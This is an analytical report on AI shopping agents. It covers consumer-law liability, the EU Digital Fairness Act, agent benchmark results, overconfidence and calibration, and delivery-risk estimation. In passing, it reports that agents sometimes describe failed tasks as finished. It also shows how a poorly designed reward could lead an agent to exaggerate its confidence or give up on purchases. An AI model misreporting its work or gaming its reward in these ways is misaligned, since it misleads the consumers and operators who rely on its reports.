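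As a company, the operator can owe the duty. Whether it does is part of what FPF calls a growing debate over agency law and fiduciary duties (duties to put another person's interests first). An operator invites consumers to delegate their shopping and agrees to follow their instructions. It may deny in its terms of service that it is anyone's agent, but that label isn't decisive under section 1.02 of the Restatement. FPF adds that courts may find a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce it.

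The opposing argument is that the operator only supplies a tool. The maker of a web browser has no duty to warn a customer about a delay notice in the customer's email, and the comment about instrumentalities seems to put buying agents in the same category. This argument gained some support in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that, on the record before the court, the one accessing Amazon's systems was the user directing the agent. If so, perhaps the consumer also does the buying, and the operator only provides software.

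The ruling doesn't go that far, although PYMNTS's headline, *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), might suggest it does. The court was applying a computer-hacking statute. Even if a court extended the reasoning to purchases, the operator could still owe duties to the user. A principal who is responsible to outsiders for a human agent's actions can still hold that agent to section 8.11.

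The case for a duty to inform the consumer is strongest when the operator manages the order after the purchase. The consumer can't see the delay notice, but the operator's system has it and can forward it with little effort. The case is much weaker for a company that only makes the browser.

### Wrong orders and card payments

An order can bind the consumer even if the agent made a mistake. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows two electronic agents to form a contract without any human reviewing the terms, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) concludes that buying agents can probably commit their users this way.

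UETA lets an individual avoid a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. Companies can't remove this right by contract, which is one reason FPF expects operators to keep confirmation prompts and spending limits.

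FPF presents this as a significant protection for people whose agents buy the wrong thing, but the wording of section 10 seems narrower. It covers errors made *by the individual*, such as typing size 8 instead of 9 at a shop's automated checkout. If the consumer asks for size 9 and the buying agent orders size 8, the consumer made no error and never dealt with the checkout. The consumer would then have to rely on the shop's returns policy, the ordinary law of mistake or a claim against the operator. Consumers in the EU and the UK are better off because they can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason.

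A confirmation screen also protects the seller, because a consumer who had the chance to correct an order will have a harder time getting out of it. If the screen shows the item, the total and the card but not the delivery date, the consumer has had no real chance to catch slow shipping.

Many consumers will turn to the card issuer before they consider suing. Under US Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge for goods not delivered as agreed is a billing error, and the official commentary lists late delivery as an example. The consumer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Visa and Mastercard's chargeback rules also let a bank reverse a payment for goods that never came.

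"As agreed" refers to the agreement with the merchant. If the merchant promised delivery by December 22 and the agent reported December 18, the issuer considers a gift that arrives on the 21st on time. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the credit card lender jointly liable for a supplier's misrepresentation or breach of contract, generally for items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. An independent operator isn't the supplier of the gift, so here too its wrong estimate gives the consumer no claim against the lender.

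The rules on unauthorized payments probably don't help either. Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use is unauthorized only if the user of the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A consumer who gave the agent a card and told it to buy a gift will struggle to show that buying the wrong gift was unauthorized, and the record of the consumer's approval makes this harder. Card protection therefore works fairly well against failures in the supply chain but poorly against the agent's own mistakes.

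### What the EU has proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, contains rules specifically for software that makes contracts for consumers. The Commission published it as a proposal on November 11, and it is not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must agree on a text, and neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared the next day. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

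The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans on misleading statements and omissions, so sellers' duties about delivery claims would largely stay the same. The rules for agents are in Articles 26 and 27.

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, including entering into contracts, without human intervention. According to Legal 500, the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) include AI systems under human oversight in this definition. Article 26 applies to any trader that offers such a system to consumers, whether a retailer with its own shopping assistant or an independent operator.

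On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether the agent asks for confirmation of every contract, only of contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price, or never. The consumer could change this setting at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal, adds that the trader would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an email. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The recitals state that consumers keep their rights even if they let the agent buy without asking.

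Article 26(4)(b) overrides the consumer's setting. If the operator receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy the gift without asking, while one that earns commission would have to ask first. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission used in its impact assessment, sees the disclosure as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

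Article 27 would relax information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. Breaking any of the new digital rules would count as an unfair practice in itself. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

Under the duties in these accounts, an agent would have to show who the seller is, but not how likely the seller is to deliver late. The accounts also mention no duty to forward a delay notice after an order is placed. Before the proposal came out, CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had warned that existing rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the risk when an agent buys the wrong product. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use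 AI agents.

### Whether existing law is enough

Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that small changes to consumer law won't be enough, because the law assumes a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction. Disclosure rules give people information to read, and bans on false advertising protect their judgment. Once an agent chooses the products and sellers and decides when to buy, that assumption may no longer hold. Bartholomew and Becher also worry that large platforms will steer their agents toward the platforms' own goods, and that consumers will find a biased algorithm harder to detect than a biased salesperson.

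Under one proposal, standardized labels would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favors affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations, and outside auditors would verify the labels. Consumers would also be able to move their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, and to switch off automation for purchases with personal meaning, such as gifts.

Many practicing lawyers think the existing rules are adequate. HSF Kramer describes the UK's consumer and competition regimes as a strong framework because they apply whether people deal with humans or AI systems. TLT, another law firm, reads the CMA as holding that consumer law can already address these risks. In the US, FPF says that long-standing statutes on electronic transactions apply to buying agents, but accepts that it is still uncertain who pays for mistakes.

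The lawyers have the better argument about false statements. Existing law was enough to hold Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and a seller that invents a delivery date has misled the consumer whether a person or a program reads it first. The professors' argument is stronger for disclosures, which are meant to reach someone who can act on them. A delay notice that stops at the agent doesn't do that, and it is unclear whether the operator has to pass it on.

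Agents could also make better use of disclosure than people do. Few shoppers would read a table of a seller's late deliveries by region and week, but an agent could read one for every seller it considers. Lawmakers could require sellers to publish these figures in a form software can use, as US airlines already publish on-time records for passengers. Bartholomew and Becher's proposed label doesn't include delivery records, but it would be a good place for the operator to show how often its own forecasts were right.

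## Estimating whether the agent will complete the purchase

The gift can't arrive by Friday unless the agent places the right order, so a forecast of its arrival has to start with the chance that the agent does so. An operator can estimate that chance by counting how often the agent has completed similar purchases or by asking the agent how confident it is. Asking is easier, but the agent's stated confidence tends to be far too high.

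### Success rates on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is the public test closest to real buying. It gave eight AI models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. The agents faced the sites' anti-bot defenses, but the researchers' software intercepted the final request, such as the one that places an order, before it reached the site. An AI judge then compared each run with a person's run of the same task.

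The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. It completed 44.2% of the daily-life tasks but only 23.1% of the travel tasks. Two lower-ranked models completed 30.8% of the travel tasks, but the percentages imply there were only 13, so each beat Sonnet by a single task. Every model failed on 68 of the 153 tasks.

Anti-bot systems stopped some runs, and with six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the confirmation page but never submitted anything, so many of these failures weren't misunderstandings. Failing to submit an order is fairly harmless to the consumer as long as the agent reports it, because the gift isn't coming but no money has been spent on the wrong one. An operator should therefore estimate separately how often the agent submits an order and how often a submitted order is right. The leaderboard for ClawBench, which now includes a second version with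 130 tasks, scores these two stages separately.

The 33.3% may overstate how often Sonnet 4.6 would complete a real purchase. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a code sent by phone, and the final request never reached the merchant, so no bank or fraud check could decline the payment. The figure also depends heavily on which sites are in the test. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' sites rather than agents, points out that a failure on a live site doesn't separate what the agent couldn't do from what the site didn't allow. The consumer doesn't get the gift in either case, but an average over 144 sites is a poor guide to a shop that blocks agents altogether.

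Newer models have since overtaken the ones in ClawBench, although in July 2026 Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, still listed 33.3% as the top score. In November, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 tasks that also required live web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 54.55%, and 32.30% of all runs passed. These agents recommended products, planned trips and did research but didn't place any orders, so their scores aren't directly comparable with ClawBench's.

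On EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of the tasks at its lowest effort setting and 45.45% at its highest, so a success rate recorded at one setting doesn't apply to another. Huang and colleagues also scored the same finished work again later, using the web pages as they were by then. The average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30, because details such as prices and availability had changed. An agent that chose the gift last week should check the listing again before it pays.

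Agents now score much higher on older benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, was one of the tests that showed agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested, but by July 2026 the top score on Steel.dev's list was 97.0%. Zhang and colleagues class the Online-Mind2Web tasks as read-only, meaning the agent looks things up but doesn't submit anything. Finding the right page is evidently easier than completing a purchase. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), whose *WebRetriever* benchmark has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites, likewise concluded that success at navigation doesn't reliably predict how useful an agent will be in practice.

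The most recent figure for shopping is 57%, from Visa's trial, which also counted suggestions. An operator with no records of its own might reasonably start by assuming about a one-in-two chance of completing a purchase on an unfamiliar site, and should have good evidence before letting an agent claim a 90% chance.

### What agents predict about their own success

Agents often overestimate their chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks and asked a separate copy of each model how likely the work was to succeed. When the copies reviewed the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Gemini's estimates from before the work began averaged 99%, so they had very little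 room to differ between easy and hard tasks.

The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. For tasks that failed, 62% of the predicted chances of success were 70% or higher, while for tasks that succeeded, only 11% were below 30%.

Models are also overconfident when they research questions on the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages, and recorded their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34.

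Those ECEs are almost exactly the differences between average confidence and the success rate (77 minus 31, and 65 minus 31). That can only happen if the models were overconfident in practically every group of predictions, so lowering all of their confidence estimates would have removed most of the error.

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) also studied web research and found that models' stated confidence was inaccurate but still informative. When models stated 90–94% confidence, the better of two models was right 53% of the time. Below 70%, accuracy was close to zero, and above 95% it was more than double the overall average. An answer given with 92% confidence might therefore have about a 50% chance of being right, but it was still much more likely to be right than one given with 65% confidence.

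An agent's estimate of whether it will succeed doesn't reliably improve as it works on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on about 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

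The kind of tool a model uses seems to affect how confident it is when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On general-knowledge questions, its confidence in the wrong answers rose from 86–88% to 95–97% when it could search and had been trained to do so. On mathematics problems, a tool for running code lowered its confidence from 97% to 87–89%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools return. A search nearly always returns something, which the model takes as support, while faulty code produces an error message.

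A shop's search page is like the search tool, since it returns products whether or not any of them is the right one. Checking the consumer's order history is more like running code, because a missing order is hard to misread. An agent should probably rely more on checks that can show something went wrong. The benefit in Xuan and colleagues' test was modest, though, because a model that is 87% confident in a wrong answer is still badly overconfident.

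None of these agents bought anything. Li et al. and Ou et al. used live websites, while the other results come from software tasks, quiz questions and mathematics. Overconfidence is so consistent across these results that it would be surprising if shopping were an exception, but its size could easily differ. For example, if an agent gets 90% of its orders right at a familiar grocery store, it can't be overconfident by more than 10 points there, because its confidence can't exceed 100%.

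### Whether early confidence means anything

An early warning that a purchase may fail would help a buyer with a Friday deadline, because the agent could still switch to another shop in time. Researchers disagree about whether agents can give such warnings.

Li and colleagues found that confidence measured halfway through a web research run was a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed. None of the measures they tried had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, while the models' stated confidence at the end reached an AUROC of 0.85. They attribute the poor halfway results to agents changing course. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average was more than eight. Confidence at the halfway point therefore often applied to a line of search that the agent later dropped.

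Kaddour and colleagues found almost the reverse on software tasks. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work did, with AUROCs of 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that finished work reassures the reviewer because it looks plausible. Midway estimates weren't much use for most of the models either. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, by an average of 46 points when it went on to succeed and 38 when it failed.

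Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. When Li and colleagues tested three of their models on command-line work, the halfway AUROC rose to between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands change files, which makes it harder to start over, and the agents changed course less often. A shopping agent can browse ten listings and abandon nine, but it has much less freedom once it has picked a seller and filled in the checkout form. Li and colleagues leave shopping to future work, but if the same pattern holds, an agent's confidence will be a poor predictor of whether it completes the purchase while it is browsing and a better one once the basket is full.

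Training might make early confidence more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on chores in a simulated household and rewarded it for stating confidence that matched the final outcome. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. At the first step, before any feedback from the simulation, its AUROC for predicting success rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

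Much of the drop in ECE came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts run longer. A constant guess of about 6% would also have had an ECE near zero, so the drop is less impressive than it looks.

A constant guess couldn't have produced the better AUROC, so Hathidara checked what the model had learned. It had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. A second simulation, a text adventure, showed some improvement at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't attribute it to the reward for accurate confidence.

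This partly reconciles the studies. An agent's early confidence can reflect how hard a task is, at least after training, but there is little evidence that it shows when a particular attempt is going wrong. Before the agent starts shopping for the gift, its confidence might help it choose between a large marketplace and a small shop with an awkward checkout. Halfway through the purchase, its confidence is a poor reason to give up or to reassure the consumer. An operator that knows how often the agent succeeds at each shop already has much of this information about difficulty without asking the agent.

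### Asking the agent to look for faults

One inexpensive remedy is to have a fresh copy of the model look for problems with the order before it estimates the probability that the order is right. Once the agent has filled the basket, the operator gives this copy the consumer's request and the checkout page, and tells it to check for problems such as a wrong size, an old address or slow shipping.

When Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to look for bugs on their software tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52, and all three models remained overconfident by at least 20 points.

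The new question lowered GPT's confidence by the same amount on good and bad work, so it didn't help distinguish them. Rescaling the original answers to fit the observed success rate worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell further on the work that failed, as it should in a useful review, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

Looking for faults is still worth the extra 29 cents or so on most orders, because a reviewer that notices the wrong size before payment lets the agent correct the basket. This helps the consumer more than a better estimate of how likely the size is to be wrong.

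### Repeating the run

An operator can also have the agent do the same task several times and see whether the results agree. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models repeatedly on 200 multi-step questions. When three runs agreed, the answer was right 87–88% of the time, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run, but the runs agreed on only 54–62% of the questions.

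To check whether its choices are consistent without placing three orders, a buying agent can fill three baskets, stop before payment, and compare the item, options, seller, price and delivery date. If the baskets match, it pays for one of them. If they don't, it can ask the consumer about the differences.

Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task in ClawBench, so three runs would cost more than $22, which could exceed the price of the gift. Three runs of GLM-5, which completed 24.2% of the tasks, would cost about $2. Agreement between runs also can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, such as misreading an ambiguous request the same way each time. In most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, the model's stated confidence at the end of one run separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among eight runs did.

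The agent can combine the two by repeating a run only when its final confidence is low. Ou and colleagues had agents retry until they reached a set level of confidence, with a limit of ten attempts. One model's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 34% to as much as 55%, with an average of about four attempts per question. Li and colleagues found that this worked better than interrupting an agent partway through. In shopping, the last safe moment to start again is just before payment, because an agent that restarts after paying may make a second purchase.

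### Using features of the whole run

Besides the agent's final confidence estimate, the operator can record how many steps the agent took, how often it repeated an action and how much its confidence fluctuated during the run. The operator then labels past runs as successes or failures and fits a small statistical model that turns these features into a probability. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes a method of this kind that beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks, in both calibration and discrimination. The model is simple enough that the operator can see which features lowered the estimate.

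The number of steps an agent has taken can help predict whether it will succeed. In ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it was retrying something that wouldn't work. Using only the step number and the length of the model's output, Hathidara predicted success on recorded runs with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. That matched or beat the trained model's confidence in two of three environments.

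These signals tell an operator little early in a run. In the opening steps of Hathidara's household tasks, step number predicted the outcome no better than chance. The signals also differ between models. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 calls per task in ClawBench because it often gave up early, so a rule that treats short runs as promising would have been badly wrong about its runs. An operator needs labeled runs for each model and has to refit the formula when the model or the websites change.

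### Training with a proper scoring rule

The remedies so far leave the model itself alone. Training can change the numbers it gives, provided that the reward favors honesty. A scoring rule is *proper* if the agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Hathidara's reward was one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If an order has a true chance *p* of being right and the agent states *c*, then

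expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p*. Similar rules can reward inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and an order had a 70% chance of being right. The expected penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the agent would learn to exaggerate in training.

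In each round of training, the model attempts the same task several times and states its confidence at every step. Each step earns a reward based on how closely the stated confidence matched the attempt's final outcome, and training adjusts the model toward the steps that earned more. Hathidara's main runs each involved 2,880 attempts (four tasks, six attempts at each, for 120 rounds). The success rate on the chores stayed about the same.

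A proper scoring rule can reduce accuracy when it is combined with the reward for doing the task. Xuan and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer stated with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence, so a model that states 0% confidence loses nothing by being wrong. In one test with a small model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.09, but accuracy fell to 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training. A buying agent with the same incentive might stop trying to buy the gift and accurately report that it had no chance of completing the purchase.

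Xuan and colleagues fixed this by giving every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer no more than zero. Accuracy recovered to 46%, but expected calibration error fell only to 0.30, from 0.53 with ordinary training.

Only a company that can train the model can use this remedy, and the evidence comes from small models. Hathidara tested it in WebShop, a simulated shop. On recorded shopping runs, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, though the test contained only about 20 successes. When the agents did the shopping themselves, they succeeded less than 2% of the time with or without the training, too rarely to show whether it helped.

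### Replacing the agent's number with its record

The cheapest remedy is to look up what happened on past orders when the agent gave the same number. Suppose an operator has records of 400 purchases on general shopping sites, and that the agent always gave one of three probabilities just before paying:

| Agent's stated chance | Past orders | Right orders | Chance to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
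| 97% | 200 | 164 | 82% |
| 90% | 150 | 96 | 64% |
| 75% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The agent's average estimate was 92%, but only 280 of the 400 orders (70%) were right. Its Brier score was 0.24. An operator would have scored better, at 0.21, by ignoring the agent and giving every order a 70% chance. Replacing the agent's estimates with the corrected numbers in the last column improves the score to 0.19. The estimates therefore contain some information about which orders were risky, and an operator can use it after correcting them.

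Recalibration doesn't change how the orders are ranked, so it can't make the estimates better at separating purchases that will be completed from those that won't. The rescaled GPT estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study had an excellent ECE, but their AUROC was 0.58, so they can't have done much more than predict roughly 35% for every task.

The next step is to adjust for the site. Suppose the agent gives the gift order 97%, which the table turns into 82%. The gift comes from a small shop where the agent has stated 97% on ten earlier orders and got only four right. Ten orders are too few to trust a rate of 40%, but too many to ignore. The operator can treat the general 82% as if it were worth 20 orders and add the shop's own:

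(4 + 20 × 0.82) / (10 + 20) = 0.68

The chance that the order is right is therefore about 68%. If the shop's record were 40 right out of 100, the same formula would give 47%, because the shop's own history would count for more. The weight of 20 is a judgment, and the operator can choose it by testing which value best predicts later orders. Public benchmarks can't supply these rates because they have too few tasks per site. ClawBench, for example, has barely more than one.

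The operator should use the agent's record to adjust its estimates outside the model, rather than show the agent the record and rely on it to adjust. Barkan and colleagues tested something close to the second approach by offering models a series of nine small coding jobs, with a dollar gained for each success and lost for each failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half. After seeing their own results, the Claude Sonnet models turned down more jobs and earned more, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Every model continued to predict success on more than half of the jobs.

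A lookup takes almost no effort per order, but keeping the records behind it takes more. Someone has to check whether each order was right, and the agent's own report isn't enough, since agents sometimes report a failed task as finished. Success rates from small groups are also unreliable. The 40% in the table is based on 50 orders and could easily be off by ten points. If the operator starts blocking every order with an estimate below 90%, it will stop learning how those orders would have turned out.

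The records also go out of date, most obviously when a shop starts blocking agents or the operator switches models. ClawBench's success rates ranged from 3.3% to 33.3% across models using the same browser software and tasks, so old records may be nearly useless after a switch. The operator can replace many of them without buying anything by running the new model on past requests and stopping at the payment page.

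## Estimating delays, substitutions and cancellations along the supply chain

The gift will arrive by Friday only if the agent places the right order, the seller has the item in stock and dispatches it on time, and the carrier delivers it on time. The agent can estimate the chance of success at each of these four steps and multiply the estimates, provided that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

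### The gift order in four steps

The figures in this example are invented. In practice, the agent would estimate its own figure, 95% here, from its record on past purchases, and the other figures from the records of sellers and carriers.

| Step | Chance of success if the earlier steps succeeded | Share of all orders that fail here | Chance of arriving by Friday once this step has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
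| Agent places the right order | 95% | 5.0% | 78% |
| Seller has the gift in stock | 94% | 5.7% | 83% |
| Seller dispatches it on time | 90% | 8.9% | 92% |
| Carrier delivers it on time | 92% | 6.4% | It has arrived |

The product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.74, so the gift has a 74% chance of arriving by Friday. Many people would probably guess higher because every step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

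The third column splits the remaining 26% among the steps. For example, 95% of orders reach the stock step and 6% of those fail there, which is 5.7% of all orders. Failures at the stock step include orders that the seller cancels or fills with a substitute. The consumer therefore has about a 15% chance of a late gift, a 6% chance of a cancellation or substitute, and a 5% chance that the agent places the wrong order or no order.

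If the agent never made a mistake, the total would rise only from 74% to 78%. If it still made mistakes as often as now but found a seller that dispatches 98% of its orders on time, the total would rise to 81%.

The chance also rises as the order passes each stage, because the risks from that stage no longer apply. It is 78% once the merchant has confirmed the right order and 92% once the seller has dispatched it on time. The agent should use the 78% only if the confirmation shows the right item, size, address and shipping speed, because an order for the wrong gift also gets an order number.

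The 74% is slightly too low because the calculation treats every step as a pass or a fail. A parcel that leaves a day late counts as a failure, even though it may still arrive by Friday.

### When the figures are separate averages

The carrier's 92% in the table applies only to correct, in-stock orders that the seller dispatched on time. An agent may have only broader averages, such as the carrier's on-time rate for all parcels and the seller's dispatch rate for all orders. Multiplying these averages is safe only if problems at one step are unrelated to problems at the others. Without that assumption, the true chance of success can be anywhere from 71% to 90%.

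The low end applies if no order ever has more than one problem. The four failure rates then simply add up: 5 + 6 + 10 + 8 = 29% of orders fail, and 71% succeed. The high end applies if the problems overlap as much as possible, so that every order with any problem is among the 10% that the seller dispatches late. Then only 10% of orders fail. In general, for four success rates,

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3 ≤ P(all four succeed) ≤ the smallest of the four

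The true figure is probably above 74% in most cases, because problems tend to occur together. But it can be lower if, for example, a seller upgrades its late parcels to express shipping. The carrier's delays will then fall mostly on parcels that left on time, and more orders will have exactly one problem.

An operator can avoid this uncertainty by following the same orders from start to finish. At each step, it counts only the orders that reached that step.

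### Storms and holiday peaks

Problems occur together when they share a cause. A snowstorm can keep packers at home and trucks off the road, and the week before Christmas strains warehouses and carriers alike. Suppose one order in eight falls in a peak week, and that within each kind of week the two steps are unrelated. These figures are also invented:

| | Ordinary weeks | Peak weeks | All orders |
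|---|---|---|---|
| Seller dispatches on time | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Carrier delivers on time | 96% | 64% | 92% |
| Both | 90% | 40% | 84% |

Multiplying the two overall averages gives 83%, close to the true 84%. An operator that checked only its yearly average would therefore see almost nothing wrong, even though a gift ordered in a peak week has only a 40% chance of getting through both steps. Including the agent's own errors and stock problems, the chance of arriving by Friday is 81% in an ordinary week and 35% in a peak week. Separate figures for December would help a gift buyer much more than a better formula for combining yearly averages.

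Shared causes also weaken backup plans. If the consumer orders a second gift from another seller and each order has a 26% chance of failing, both will fail about 7% of the time, provided the failures are unrelated. In a peak week with the figures above, both will fail 42% of the time. A storm that closes a depot used by both parcels would make the backup even less useful.

### Measured rates of late delivery

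In *Uncertainty-Aware Delivery Delay Duration Prediction via Multi-Task Deep Learning*, Faulkner, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 10 million shipments from a logistics provider. The share that arrived late ranged from 3.28% to 10.79%, depending on which of four locations the shipment came from. Other measured rates are both lower and higher:

| Orders | What counts as late | Share late |
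|---|---|---|
| Logistics provider, four locations, 2022–2024 | Arrives at least a day after the planned date | 3.3% to 10.8% |
| Collage.com, a US retailer of customized photo products | Arrives after the promised date | 1.8% |
| GOAT's next-day orders, 2019–2022 | Ships on the second business day or later | More than 16% |

The three rows use different definitions, so they don't show which company is more reliable. They are still evidence that an agent shouldn't assume a single late rate for online shopping.

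Comparable public figures for grocery substitutions and for cancellations by hotels are scarce, so an operator will probably have to collect its own. The substitution rate depends on whether it counts items or orders. If a store has a 3% chance of replacing each item, independently of the others, it could truthfully report that it supplies 97% of items as ordered, even though 60% of its 30-item orders would contain at least one substitute.

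A hotel's cancellation rate usually counts cancellations by guests. A traveler wants to know how often the hotel or booking site cancels, which is presumably a much smaller number.

### Why a promised date is not a forecast

A seller's promised date may be a poor forecast for an agent to use, because the seller can change how often it is late just by promising a different date.

In an experiment, Collage.com varied the delivery estimates on its website while keeping the actual delivery speed the same. *Sooner or Later?* reports that promising faster delivery increased sales and profits, but also led to more returns and fewer repeat customers. In a 2021 conference version of the study, based on 212,340 transactions, Cui and Lu found that promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%.

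The share of the retailer's orders that arrive late also depends on the delivery date it promises. Using its delivery records, Cui, Lu and colleagues report in *Promising Delivery Speed in Online Retail* that 1.8% of orders were late under the usual promise. With the same arrival dates, 13.7% would have been late if the retailer had promised delivery three days sooner, and 0.6% if it had promised delivery three days later. In their model, promising faster delivery than usual was the most profitable choice unless losing a customer was very costly.

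Sellers elsewhere have a similar incentive. Columbia Business School describes research in which shortening the estimated delivery time by one day raised demand by 1.98% on average, about as much as a 3.14% price cut.

A retailer with a good delivery forecast may not show it to the customer. Salari, Liu and Shen, in *Real-Time Delivery Time Forecasting and Promising in Online Retailing* (2022), used data from the Chinese retailer JD.com to predict a probability for each possible delivery day, then chose the day to promise by weighing the cost of promising too early against the cost of promising too late. In simulations, sales were 6.1% higher under this policy than under JD.com's own. A buyer with a deadline needs those probabilities, but sees only the date that best suits the retailer's costs.

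*Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2025) notes that retailers often base promised delivery dates on the median of a forecast, and that up to half of all orders arrive after the median. The retailer in the study instead used fixed tables of transit times, which predicted the exact delivery date for 49.5% of orders. The tables identified only 3.8% of late deliveries in advance, so a buying agent that repeated their dates would have given buyers no warning of almost all late deliveries.

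An agent can still use a promised date by checking how often the seller has met such dates. If the seller has met 86% of them, the agent can report an 86% chance that it will meet the next one. If the seller changes its policy, the operator has to restart the count because the old record covers a different kind of promise.

### Forecasting the date as a distribution

A forecast is more useful to a buyer with a deadline if it gives a probability for every possible delivery date. The simplest way to make such a forecast is to count how many past orders arrived within each number of days. Suppose the operator has 200 past orders from the gift's seller to the same region, and 160 of them arrived within 11 days. An order that the agent correctly places on December 7 then has about an 80% chance of arriving by December 18. That is slightly higher than the 78% in the four-step calculation, because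 some parcels that leave late still arrive in time.

The count has to include cancelled orders and lost parcels as failures. The operator must also wait until all 200 orders have had their full 11 days. If it counts only the parcels that have already arrived, the slowest ones will be missing and the seller will look faster than it is.

Counting works less well when few past orders resemble the new one, for example if the seller has sent only three parcels to this region in December. Quantile regression can use less similar orders by learning how delivery times depend on features such as distance, weight, carrier and season. It predicts the time within which a chosen share of orders will arrive, rather than the average delivery time that ordinary regression predicts.

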